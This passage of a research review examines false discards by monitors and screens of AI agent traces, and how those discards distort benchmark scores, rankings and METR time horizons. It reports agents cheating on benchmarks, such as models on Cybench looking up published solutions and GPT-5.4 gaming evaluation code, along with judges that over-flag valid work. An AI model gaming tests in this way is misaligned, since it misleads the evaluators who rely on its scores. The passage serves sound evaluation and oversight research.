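Some of EarlyEval's accuracy may come from recognising hard tasks. It trains on other agents' attempts at the same tasks, so it can learn which tasks agents usually fail. Removing the task description from its features made almost no difference, but the file names and error messages in a trace can also identify the task. Recognising hard tasks helps estimate the score of an agent that resembles earlier ones, but relying on it is riskier when the evaluator wants to know whether a new agent has solved a task that earlier agents couldn't.

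### When the best candidate doesn't survive

In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied a screen that chooses which corrections to test. Their agent, a small language model, had failed at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. For each failed run, they picked three points where the agent could have acted differently and collected about six alternative actions at each. They then let the agent continue from each alternative several times and counted how often it succeeded, which took the most computation.

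A screen can avoid most of those trials by keeping one alternative at each point and discarding the rest. One screen kept the first suggestion from Qwen3.8-flash, a language model that had read the record of the failed run. Another kept the action recommended by a planning program with access to the full state of the simulated house, including the contents of closed cupboards. Each screen cut the number of trials per failed run from 107 to 30.

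The language model kept the best alternative action in only 22% of failed runs, while the planner kept it in 81%. Keeping one alternative at random would have kept the best one about 16% of the time. Over 60 failed runs, that is about 10 runs, compared with about 13 for the language model, so the language model may have been no better than chance.

The corrections that passed this screen had some value. After five trials of each, the chosen one raised the agent's chance of success by 27 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a random alternative. But testing every alternative raised it by 82 points, and the planner's screen came within about 4 points of that.

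The planner's advantage depended on having the right kind of extra information. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Liao and Liang gave a similar screen the identity of the product the customer wanted. The action it favoured was the best one in only 20% to 29% of failed runs, and with one of the two agents the screen did worse than trying every alternative once.

### A monitor that did worse than chance

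*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that used fixed rules rather than a language model. The agents answered questions using simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. The monitor withheld an answer if the agent had made two tool errors or if the answer contained a number that did not appear in any of the tools' replies.

In Gurram's test with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%, because some of those answers would have been wrong. The monitor's rules therefore accounted for only about 4 of the 23 percentage points.

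Those figures came from a crude correctness test that looked for words from a reference text in each answer. Gurram later built a stricter check that recomputes what the tools should have returned, and applied it to the 475 tasks where this was possible. The monitor had withheld answers to 186 of these tasks. In a control run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong and 86 right. Withholding 186 answers at random would, on average, have caught about 130 wrong ones and lost only 56 right ones.

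Some of the difference comes from variation between runs. Two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini differ on about 15% of tasks, so the agent may have answered some of the 86 wrongly in the monitored run. The number rule was also badly designed. By the cruder test, only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers. For the tool-error rule, the figure was 85%.

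### Comparing a screen with random discarding

A screen that discards a quarter of all traces at random will discard, on average, a quarter of the bad ones and a quarter of the valid ones. A useful screen's false-discard rate, the share of valid traces it discards, must therefore be lower than the share of all traces it discards. If it discards valid traces at a higher rate than traces overall, the evaluator would do better to discard the same number at random.

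The table below makes this comparison for the screens with enough published figures, including the betting method that Chen and colleagues tested on software bugs. For Liao and Liang, the last column is the share of failed runs in which the screen lost the best alternative.

| Screen | Share of everything discarded | Share of valid work discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Advani: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | About 8% |
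| Advani: word-frequency classifier | 10% | About 5% |
| Chen and colleagues: betting method | 27% | 14% |
| Liao and Liang: language model's suggestion | 84% | 78% |
| Liao and Liang: planner's action | 84% | 19% |
| Gurram: fixed rules | 39% | 60% |

The planner's screen discarded 84% of the alternatives but still kept the best one most of the time, which is better than random selection would have done. Sonnet's false-discard rate of 8% was only slightly below the 10% expected from random flagging. The fixed rules did worse than chance, discarding 60% of the correct answers when random discarding would have removed 39%.

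A screen can beat random discarding just by recognising hard tasks, so random discarding is a weak baseline. An evaluator who knows how often earlier attempts at each task failed can also compare the screen with a baseline that discards attempts at the tasks with the highest failure rates, without reading any traces. If the screen does no better than this second baseline at the same discard rate, there is no reason to have it read the traces.

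## Why monitors flag valid work

A monitor usually gives a reason for flagging a trace, but the reason may not be what caused the flag. In Kezendirane's test, for example, Llama gave false explanations for correct flags. Researchers can identify the cause more reliably by changing what the monitor sees or what it has to look for, and checking whether its verdicts change.

### Missing evidence

Some monitors lack access to the facts that would show whether the work is valid. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, such as browsers and office software. It compared a language model judge that looks at screenshots with a program that reads an application's data directly. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps that seemed to matter, and studied the screenshots from those steps. It could also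 ask for more screenshots. The program looked up the final state in saved files, databases and the applications themselves. Both used the same checklist for each task.

On 120 completed tasks, the judge's verdict matched the human verdict on 95, and the program's verdict matched it on 113. The gap was smaller for single checklist items, where the judge matched on 92.2% and the program on 97.3%. Mistakes in desktop software can be tiny on screen. For example, an agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or change a setting inside a panel that is mostly hidden.

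These examples are failed runs that look successful, and the totals don't separate failed runs the judge accepted from valid runs it rejected, so the comparison doesn't give a false-discard rate. However, long checklists do make false discards more likely. OpenComputer tasks average about seven checklist items, and a run must satisfy all of them to succeed. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of satisfied items, independently, it would reject 13% of valid runs with seven items. Wrongly passing an item is less likely to change the verdict, because the judge may still catch another failed item.

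The program also needed many repairs before it did this well. At first it agreed with people on only 85.2% of the tasks, or about 102 of 120. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple practice tasks and compared the program's verdicts with a language model's. They traced 76 disagreements to errors in the program and fixed 68 of them. They also left out tasks that a program couldn't check reliably, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right two boxes. A judge with screenshots might have done better on those tasks.

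In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks and replaced part of the evidence in each trace with a marker. The marker stood for a group of tool calls in one version, work passed to a second agent in another, and the earlier history of the run in the third. Seven language models judged the full and shortened traces. Among verdicts that were correct with the full trace, about 31% were replaced by a wrong verdict or no usable answer in each of the first two versions, and 20% were in the third. When a model gave no usable answer, it had usually declined to decide.

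The effect depended on how the model had to reach its verdict. The two middle columns below cover the two benchmarks with clear "accept" and "reject" verdicts, and the last column covers all four benchmarks.

| How the model judged the shortened trace | Correct acceptances that became rejections | Correct rejections that became acceptances | Traces left without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict straight away | 6.6% | 41.3% | 1.3% |
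| First decided whether the evidence was sufficient | 4.7% | 29.4% | 19.6% |
| Could ask for the hidden steps | 13.1% | 26.2% | 6.7% |
| Reviewed its own earlier verdict | 5.4% | 24.8% | 32.7% |

With every method, hiding steps was much more likely to make the models start accepting a bad trace than start rejecting a good one. The danger to valid work comes largely from missing verdicts, shown in the last column. If a screen treats a missing verdict as a flag, the fourth method would stop about a third of all traces, including some valid ones, though the figures don't show how many. Models that could ask for the hidden steps wrongly rejected the most good traces. They asked in only 37% of cases, but that doesn't explain why they did worse than models that couldn't ask.

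Restoring the hidden steps corrected 85.5% of the verdicts that had become wrong or gone missing. Some of that recovery came from just asking again. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again with the steps still hidden corrected 23% to 33%, compared with 74% to 83% when the steps were restored. On one benchmark, where models had to label traces safe or unsafe, many of the original correct verdicts were probably lucky, so it isn't surprising that they changed. Balanced accuracy there was only 51% to 66% with the full trace, and guessing would give 50%.

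### A general tendency to flag

When evidence is missing, a monitor's verdict may depend mostly on how readily it flags anything. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) introduces a test that separates detecting a fault from merely flagging often. A scripted customer-service agent correctly handles refund requests by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, issuing a refund or passing the case to a person, and replying. Mohammadi then copies the run, adds one fault, such as a skipped eligibility check, and replays the copy so that the tools' responses fit the changed actions. Every faulty run can then be compared with its clean original.

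*Paired discrimination* is the difference between how often a monitor flags the faulty runs and how often it flags their originals:

$$\Delta = \text{share of faulty runs flagged} - \text{share of their clean originals flagged}.$$

A monitor that flags 74% of the faulty runs and 74% of the originals scores zero, even though a catch rate of 74% looks respectable.

The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model, and it received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, so for those kinds the judge got the same text for the faulty run as for the original and couldn't tell them apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. It gave the same verdicts on the originals, so its paired discrimination was zero for all four kinds.

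The catch rates differed because Mohammadi had planted the faults in different kinds of request. Among clean runs, the judge flagged 13 of 17 full refunds, 10 of 17 refunds with a fee deducted, 10 of 16 requests about orders already refunded, and none of the other 50. Some faults, such as refunding the wrong amount, could occur only where a refund was due, and the judge flagged those requests most often even when the run was clean. Catch rates alone would therefore have made the judge look good at finding these faults.

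The judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs. The prompt had told it not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure, but this evidently wasn't enough. Subtracting the average flag rate on clean runs from the rate on faulty ones doesn't fully correct for this over-flagging. The judge caught 61% of all faults, 28 percentage points above its rate on clean runs, but its paired discrimination was only 16 points. The subtraction overstates discrimination because so many of the faults are in requests that the judge tends to flag anyway.

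The judge's tendency to flag clean runs wasn't stable. Two months later, Mohammadi reran the same model with the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs it. The judge flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs instead of 33, and 111 of its 400 verdicts changed. An evaluator who measured the false-discard rate before such an update would need to measure it again.

In a second experiment, Mohammadi varied what the judge saw and what it had to do. The table shows how many clean runs the judge flagged.

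| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check every step |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw only the request and reply** | 32 of 141 | 22 of 141 |
| **Saw every step** | 0 of 141 | 0 of 141 |

Showing the judge the steps removed all the false flags, whichever instruction it had. Telling it to check steps it couldn't see made no clear difference. These results are stronger evidence than OpenComputer provides that missing information leads monitors to flag valid work, because all the runs in question here are valid. But the valid runs all follow the same script, so they don't show that the judge would accept more varied valid work.

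Giving a monitor the full trace doesn't help if it flags almost every run. Llama 3.1 8B was given every step and told to check each one, and it flagged 397 of 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. It caught 99% of the faulty runs, but its paired discrimination was about zero. In a test with only faulty runs, it would have looked like the best judge in the study.

Paired discrimination doesn't replace the false-discard rate. A monitor that flags 90% of faulty runs and 50% of their valid originals has the same score as one that flags 40% of faulty runs and no originals, but the first would discard half of all valid work and the second none.

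### Vague rules

Even with all the evidence, a monitor may lack the evaluator's criteria for separating honest work from cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether the agents had cheated, and gave the same verdict on 93.6% of 1,258 runs.

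Two judges can agree often just by chance. If each flagged a random 5% of runs, they would agree on about 90% of them, because both would clear nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge flags, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Across all the runs in BAITBENCH, kappa was 0.87, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement.

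On one of the three tasks, chance-corrected agreement between the two judges, Claude and GPT-5.4, was only 0.52. The agents had to predict labels set by coin flips, so an honest program could expect to get about half of them right. The judges agreed on 86.4% of the 420 runs, but with their flag rates they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Claude flagged 49 runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 88, but only 41 runs received both flags, so a screen using GPT-5.4 would have discarded 47 runs that Claude didn't flag. The gap was widest for Gemini 3 Flash, with 8 flags from Claude and 20 from GPT-5.4 in 60 runs, so the choice of judge could also change how agents compare.

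Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges' different noise thresholds. The prompt tells the judges to flag a solution that does well on the public test and worse on the hidden one, but it doesn't set a minimum gap. In the smallest version of the task, the public test has only 20 cases, so a program that guesses at random would get at least 60% of them right about a quarter of the time.

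The agents were also told to keep trying new programs and save the one that scored best. After ten independent random attempts, the best score would be at least 65% about three-quarters of the time. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and end up with a public score that overstates how well its program works. The prompt counts some gaps between public score and actual performance as cheating even if they come from ordinary optimisation, so some flagged agents may have broken no rule.

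The judges agreed on about 97% of runs in the other two tasks, where the shortcut was often visible in the submitted code. The coin-flip task is more like the disputed EvilGenie problem, where an agent could pass only by giving the wrong answer the test required. In such cases, the evaluator has to decide what the rule is before more evidence can help. The coin-flip prompt could have stated how large a gap counts, given the number of test cases.

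Two judges can make the same mistake, so adding a second judge won't catch every error. Prasad and colleagues collected 31 human labels, mostly for difficult runs. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25 clear cases. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, but the human disagreed with both of them on five of the 23. Because the researchers chose the cases for their difficulty, these figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary runs. They also don't show how many of the errors were false flags.

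### Misleading wording

A monitor can also react to how an agent describes its work. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), agents reviewed their own plans before acting, and the review halted 4 of 250 harmless runs, each time because of cautionary wording such as a reminder to verify the user's permission. That rate is low, and an agent checking its own plan differs from a monitor reading a finished trace. But if trace monitors react the same way, agents that write down their concerns would lose more valid work than agents that don't.

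There is some evidence that wording affects trace monitors too. One of the faults in Mohammadi's test is a promise, added at the end of the reply, that nothing in the run supports. The judge that checked every step caught all eight promises of a voucher, but only 1 of 42 promises about a replacement, a cancelled subscription or a courier. These mistakes are misses rather than false flags, but all four kinds of promise are equally baseless, so the difference must come from what the sentences say.

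Evaluators can easily test whether an agent's wording caused a flag. They can reword the agent's remarks in a few flagged but valid traces, leave the actions and outputs unchanged, and run the monitor again. If the flag disappears, the monitor was reacting to the wording.

### Unusual but honest methods

An honest agent may solve a task in a way the monitor doesn't expect, which would probably cause false flags. For instance, Lu and colleagues' audit agent looks for suspiciously high scores from simple code, and a clever new solution could fit that description. In KernelBench-Verified, both judges flagged two kernels for using a normal programming technique.

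To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to compare how often a monitor flags conventional and unconventional honest solutions to the same tasks. Part of Mohammadi's study comes close to this, though it wasn't designed for it. Besides the scripted runs, Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 refund requests by itself. A program that checks eight rules, such as whether the refund is the right amount, found nothing wrong with 47 of these runs.

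Mohammadi then applied a stricter rule, which required the agent to take the same steps as the script in the same order. On the scripted runs, this rule had caught all 50 faults of the kind it was written for and flagged no clean runs. It flagged 27 of the 47 runs by the real agent. In most of these, the agent had passed the case to a person more than once, and in 17 it had done so without checking eligibility. The written procedure requires that check before any money moves, but passing a case to a person doesn't move money.

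This rule shows how a test on uniform runs can hide false flags, but because it is a fixed program, it doesn't show how a language model would treat the same work. The language-model judge that read every step did much better, flagging 4 of the 47. In all four, the agent had repeated a tool call. The same judge had flagged none of the 141 scripted runs, which never repeat a tool call.

A repeated call is usually harmless, so the four flags may be false ones caused by a departure from the usual steps. But the prompt's examples of faults include looking up an order again when the agent needed the refund policy. The eight-rule program can't detect that fault, so some of the flags may have been correct. Even if all four were wrong, 4 of 47 is compatible with a false-discard rate from about 2% to 20%. Repeating a call is also only a small departure from the script, so the result is weak evidence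 of how a monitor would treat an honest solution that takes a completely different approach.

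## How false discards change the tasks and scores reported

When a monitor flags an attempt, the evaluator can count it as a failure, as METR normally does with cheating, or leave it out and average over the rest. If some of the flagged attempts were valid, either choice can make the reported score wrong. False discards can also remove whole tasks from the results.

### Counting a discard as a failure, or leaving it out

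Suppose at first that no agent cheats, so every success is real. Let $s$ be the agent's true success rate, $a$ the share of its successes that the monitor flags, and $b$ the share of its failures that the monitor flags. If the monitor screens for failures, $a$ is the false-discard rate and $b$ is the catch rate. If it screens for cheating, every flag is a mistake, whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

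If the evaluator counts discards as failures, then

$$\text{reported score} = s(1-a).$$

The score is too low by $sa$. It doesn't depend on $b$, because a flagged failure counts as a failure anyway.

If the evaluator leaves discards out, then

$$\text{reported score} = \frac{s(1-a)}{s(1-a) + (1-s)(1-b)}.$$

The screen multiplies the true odds of success (successes divided by failures) by $(1-a)/(1-b)$. Unless an agent always or never succeeds, its score is therefore right only when $a = b$. The score is too low if the monitor flags successes more often than failures, and too high if it flags failures more often.

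A good failure screen flags failures more often than successes, so leaving out the runs it discards inflates the score. With a perfect screen, any agent that had succeeded even once would score 100%. When Chen and colleagues tested the betting method on software bugs, leaving out the stopped runs raised the success rate from 18.3% to 21.6%, whereas counting them as failures would have lowered it to 15.8%.

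Some audits cover only successful attempts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) used a language model to judge whether 3,810 attempts with full marks had earned them. Such an audit never flags a failed attempt, so $b = 0$ and every false flag lowers the score, whether flagged attempts are counted as failures or excluded. If an honest agent with a true success rate of 50% lost a fifth of its successes to false flags, it would score 40% if they were counted as failures and 44% if they were excluded.

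### A reversed ranking

If a monitor flags the same share of successes for every agent, and the same share of failures, the scores change but the ranking doesn't. The ranking can change when these shares differ between agents. For example, agent B can rank above a better agent A if the monitor flags a larger share of A's successes.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 45% |
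| Successes flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Failures flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Score if discards count as failures | 40% | 43% |
| Score if the evaluator leaves discards out | 46% | 45% |

Counting discards as failures puts B ahead, while leaving them out keeps A ahead but cuts its lead from five points to less than one. With the other rates unchanged, A falls behind B once the monitor flags more than 14.5% of A's successes if discards count as failures, or more than 22% if they are left out.

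Running more attempts doesn't fix this. With 100 attempts per agent, chance would make it hard to tell A from B, but with 10,000 it would have little effect, and B's false lead of almost three points would look well established.

No published study appears to have executed everything that a language-model monitor discarded and then compared the agents' scores with and without the screen. The reversal therefore follows from the formulas, but nobody has observed it yet. The closest evidence comes from EarlyEval's decision trees, which Shi and colleagues tested on finished runs with known outcomes. The trees lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by more than twice as many points as the average agent's, so one screen can affect some agents more than others. Language-model monitors can also affect agents unevenly. The ResearchGym inspector, for example, gave most of its "needs review" verdicts to Claude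 Code and Codex.

### When a whole task disappears

Evaluators often give an agent several attempts at each task. If the monitor flags every attempt and the evaluator excludes them, the task disappears from that agent's results. If the evaluator counts them as failures instead, the task stays in the results, but the agent appears unable to do it.

How often a task loses all its attempts depends on whether flags fall on the same tasks. With a 30% flag rate and three attempts per task, independent flags would remove every attempt at $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of tasks. If the monitor always flags either all the attempts at a task or none, 30% of tasks would lose every attempt. The table adds an intermediate case with the same overall flag rate.

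| Where the flags fall | Tasks lost with three attempts | Tasks lost with six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at 30% on every task | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| At 90% on a quarter of tasks and 10% on the rest | 18% | 13% |
| On all attempts at a task or none | 30% | 30% |

Extra attempts make a task much less likely to be lost to false flags if the flags are independent, but they hardly help if the flags are triggered by something in the task itself. Mohammadi's judge was closer to the second case, shown in the lower rows, because all its flags on clean runs were for three kinds of request.

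A task can also lose its only success while its failures remain. Suppose the monitor flags each success independently with a 20% probability. A task that an agent solved in all three attempts has a 0.8% chance of losing every success and appearing unsolved, compared with 20% for a task solved only once. Hard tasks are therefore more likely than easy ones to wrongly appear unsolved, even if the monitor flags all successes at the same rate.

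False discards may also remove some kinds of tasks more than others. If monitors tend to flag unfamiliar methods, tasks that require those methods will be lost more often, leaving a more conventional set. For example, a benchmark might have 80 conventional tasks and 20 unusual ones. Agent C solves 60% of the conventional tasks and 20% of the unusual ones, for a score of 52%. Agent D solves 50% and 70%, for a score of 54%. Without the unusual tasks, C scores 60% and D scores 50%, so their ranking reverses even though the evaluator has scored every remaining attempt correctly.

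There is still little evidence that false discards change the tasks and scores reported. *AgentLens* (2026) grades successful coding runs by comparing them with a reference built from other successful runs. Some valid solutions received low grades partly because the reference contained nothing like them. Seven of the eight models also received lower grades when the reference excluded their own runs, which suggests that a model benefits when the reference includes its style. Both effects were small. Leaving out the unusual but valid runs reduced the share of passes classed as lucky from 10.7% to 9.4% and didn't change how the models ranked by that share.

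Removing tasks can change scores. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) dropped the tasks that an automated audit had flagged as faulty from five benchmarks, and the average score rose on all five. Even dropping only the tasks with major faults moved scores enough to matter for rankings. The higher scores may well be more accurate, since a faulty task can reject correct work. But if a monitor removed sound tasks by mistake, readers would see the same kind of change and couldn't tell it was an error. In a system such as AutoBenchmark, which builds new tasks on earlier ones, the mistake would also affect later rounds.

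### Results that depend on the best attempt

Losing a few attempts may barely change an average, but some results, such as the fastest program an agent has written or whether it can carry out a certain cyberattack, depend on a single attempt.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, of which one scores 90 and nine score 50. The average is 54 and the best is 90. The 90-point attempt probably uses an unusual method, so suppose the monitor has a 40% chance of flagging it and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. If the evaluator leaves out the flagged attempts, the expected average falls by about 1.5 points, but the expected best score falls by about 16, because there is a 40% chance that the evaluator reports a best score of 50 instead of 90.

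Repeated attempts help offset false discards if the agent succeeds often. The table shows the chance that an agent gets at least one recorded success in ten attempts when the monitor discards 20% of successes.

| Success rate per attempt | No screen | Independent discards | Discards that hit every success on a task or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 34% | 32% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 80% |

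Independent discards barely affect an agent that succeeds half the time, because it has other successes. They do more harm to an agent that rarely succeeds, since it may have no other success to replace a discarded one. Evaluators looking for the first sign of a new ability are usually testing an agent of this kind. The loss can be severe, as in Liao and Liang's experiment, where the language model discarded the best alternative action in 78% of failed runs.

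### When most of the flags are right

When agents cheat, accepting every success can distort the results far more than a few false discards would. Shao and colleagues could compare the score obtained through a shortcut with a defensible score without it in five cases. The shortcuts added between 0.447 and 1.00, with the largest increase going to an empty submission. Because these were confirmed faults, they don't show how much cheating inflates a typical score.

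*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect across 23 medium-difficulty exercises from Cybench, a benchmark in which agents break into practice systems and retrieve a secret string as proof. The 22 models tested could search the web, where people had published solutions. Each model attempted each exercise once with no instruction about cheating, once with an instruction not to cheat, and once with a strict warning that listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure.

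Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every trace and labelled it as cheating or clean. It tended to miss cheats in traces of more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious commands and web queries. The program also flagged valid work. For example, reading the secret file is valid as the last step of an attack on the practice system, but the same command is cheating if the agent runs it on its own machine to look for the answer. The model reconsidered its disagreements with the program, and a person settled those that remained.

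The average pass rate was 41.5% when agents had no instruction about cheating, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without signs of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 involved cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench found far less cheating. CAISI found it in about 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful traces. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their broader definition and part to the lack of any instruction against cheating.

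To include cheating in the formula, let $h$ be the share of all attempts that pass by cheating and $c$ the share of those that the screen catches. If discards count as failures, then

$$\text{reported score} = s(1-a) + h(1-c),$$

where $s$ now counts only honest successes. Without a screen, the score is $s + h$. In the Cybench test with no instruction, $s$ was 26.1% and $h$ was 15.4%. A monitor that caught 90% of the cheats and flagged 5% of the honest successes would report 26.3%. That is almost exactly right, partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

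Even a screen that caught every cheat could do more harm than good if it flagged too many honest successes. The break-even rate of false flags is $h/s$, at which the screen discards as many honest successes as cheats.

| Instruction to the agents | Pass rate | Passed without cheating | False-discard rate at which a perfect cheat-catcher distorts the average as much as no screen |
|---|---|---|---|
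| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 59% |
| Plain instruction | 42.2% | 36.0% | 17% |
| Strict warning | 36.6% | 34.4% | 6% |

Changing one paragraph of the prompt can determine whether the same monitor makes scores more or less accurate. With no instruction, cheating was so common that even a very careless screen would have brought the average closer to the truth. Under the strict warning, a false-discard rate of 6% would have distorted the average about as much as the remaining cheats did. Fourteen of the 22 models had no cheated passes under that warning, so screening could only have lowered their scores.

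The label "cheating" also needs caution because Kouremetis and colleagues applied it to any web search for the exercise's solution, whether or not the search turned up anything useful. Some of those agents may have found nothing and solved the exercise themselves, so the 15-point gap is an upper estimate of how many passes depended on cheating, as long as the audit missed few cheats. In the test with no instruction, the agents also hadn't been told that such searches were forbidden.

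The results for individual models depend heavily on how flagged attempts are treated. The first three columns of figures come from the test with no instruction.

| Model | Flagged attempts accepted | Counted as failures | Left out | Clean passes after a plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% | 35% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 65% | 83% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 43% | 53% | 39% |
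| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 9% | 20% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated or tried to cheat in 15 of its 23 attempts and passed the other eight cleanly. Leaving out the flagged attempts therefore gives it a perfect score on eight exercises. If they count as failures, it drops below Claude Sonnet 4.6, although it passed 19 exercises to Sonnet's 14. (The difference in clean passes, eight against ten, is well within chance. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four exercises.)

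After the plain instruction, Opus passed 20 exercises without cheating, up from eight, an increase much too large to put down to chance. So counting its cheats as failures greatly understated what it could do, even if every flag was correct. Zero is a reasonable score for an attempt that broke the rules, but it isn't evidence that the agent would have failed without cheating. GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern, going from two clean passes to nine.

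Readers can't allow for this unless they know how the evaluator treated excluded attempts. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 excludes cheated attempts from its software-engineering scores but doesn't describe a similar audit for cybersecurity. "Excludes" could mean either that the attempts count as failures or that they drop out of the total. On Cybench, Opus 4.8 scores 35% if cheated attempts count as failures and 100% if they are dropped.

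### How flagged runs change METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates its main measure, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The agent attempts each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs for possible cheating, and several people then review those runs and settle the scores. A false flag from a language model shouldn't affect the result unless the reviewers make the same mistake. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, measured as the time a human expert needs, and finds where the curve reaches 50%.

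How flagged runs were counted appears to have made a large difference to GPT-5.4's result. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, puts its time horizon at about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. The same article gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 would be far behind it under the first rule and slightly ahead under the second. The article is AI-generated and relays figures shared by an observer, so it is weaker evidence than METR's own reports.

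METR itself published the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap was much wider. Even the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, had a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which fits the Cybench results.

These gaps come from runs that METR's reviewers judged to be cheating. False discards would shorten a time horizon too, and a simplified version of the curve shows by how much. Suppose that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, and let $H$ be the true time horizon. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then $H/(H+t)$. If the evaluator wrongly counts a share $a$ of successes as failures, the reported chance is

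$$\frac{(1-a)H}{H+t},$$

which falls to one half at $t = H(1-2a)$. A 5% false-discard rate would shorten the time horizon by 10%, and a 20% rate would shorten it by 40%. METR fits the whole curve at once, so its estimates would shift by somewhat different amounts.

METR also reports the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and false discards affect this figure more. On the same assumptions, a 5% false-discard rate shortens it by 25%. At a 20% rate there is no such length, because even an agent that never failed would be recorded as succeeding only 80% of the time.

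The false discard rate may also rise with task length, since longer tasks tend to produce longer traces. A monitor that reads traces in pieces and wrongly flags 1% of valid pieces, independently, would flag about 39% of valid 50-piece traces. The longest tasks, which matter most for a capable agent's time horizon, would lose the largest share of their valid traces.

There are few long tasks to lose. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, it more than doubled the number that take a human expert eight hours or longer, but only to 31. If the screen flagged either all of a task's runs or none of them, a 30% flag rate would remove about nine of the 31. METR lost long tasks in a similar way when it excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's flagged runs.

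## How to measure false discards and correct for them

An evaluator who drops every flagged trace can't tell which of them were valid, because none of them is ever executed.

### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. Doctors often check its results with a definitive test in only some patients, mostly those who tested positive. Accuracy figures calculated from those patients alone can be badly wrong, a problem called *partial verification bias*.

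*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) uses an example in which 2,688 patients had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 also had angiography, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis.

| | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out | Never checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative scan | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

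Among the checked patients, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases (97.5%) but cleared only 39 of 271 healthy people (14.4%). Both figures are misleading because doctors checked 30% of the patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative one.

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each checked patient more than once, to represent the unchecked patients with the same scan result. Each checked patient with a positive scan counts as 1,423/427, or about 3.3 patients, and each one with a negative scan counts as 1,265/44, or about 29. The five missed cases then represent about 144. The detection rate falls to 81.9%, and the share of healthy people cleared rises to 59.2%. Because the estimated detection rate depends heavily on five patients, its 95% interval runs from 68% to 93%.

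The correction assumes that the decision to check a patient depended only on recorded facts, such as the scan result. If doctors also considered something they didn't record, such as how ill a patient looked, the checked patients may not represent the unchecked ones. Arifin and Yusof also analysed the data with a model in which the decision can depend on the disease itself, and estimated a detection rate of 71.2%.

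Evaluators can overestimate how many discarded traces were valid if they check only those that developers complain about. Suppose that 45 of 135 discarded traces are valid, and that the developer appeals 30 of the valid ones and 10 of the others. Three-quarters of the appealed traces are valid. Applying that share to all 135 would give an estimate of 101 valid traces, more than twice the true number. The evaluator could correct the estimate if they knew that valid traces were six times as likely to be appealed, but normally nobody would know that.

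### Auditing a random sample of discards

Choosing the discards at random solves this problem, because the evaluator then knows how likely each one was to be checked. In the example with 1,000 traces and 135 discards, suppose the evaluator checks 30 discards drawn at random and finds 10 valid. Each checked discard represents 135/30 = 4.5 discards, so the estimate is 10 × 4.5 = 45 valid discards in all.

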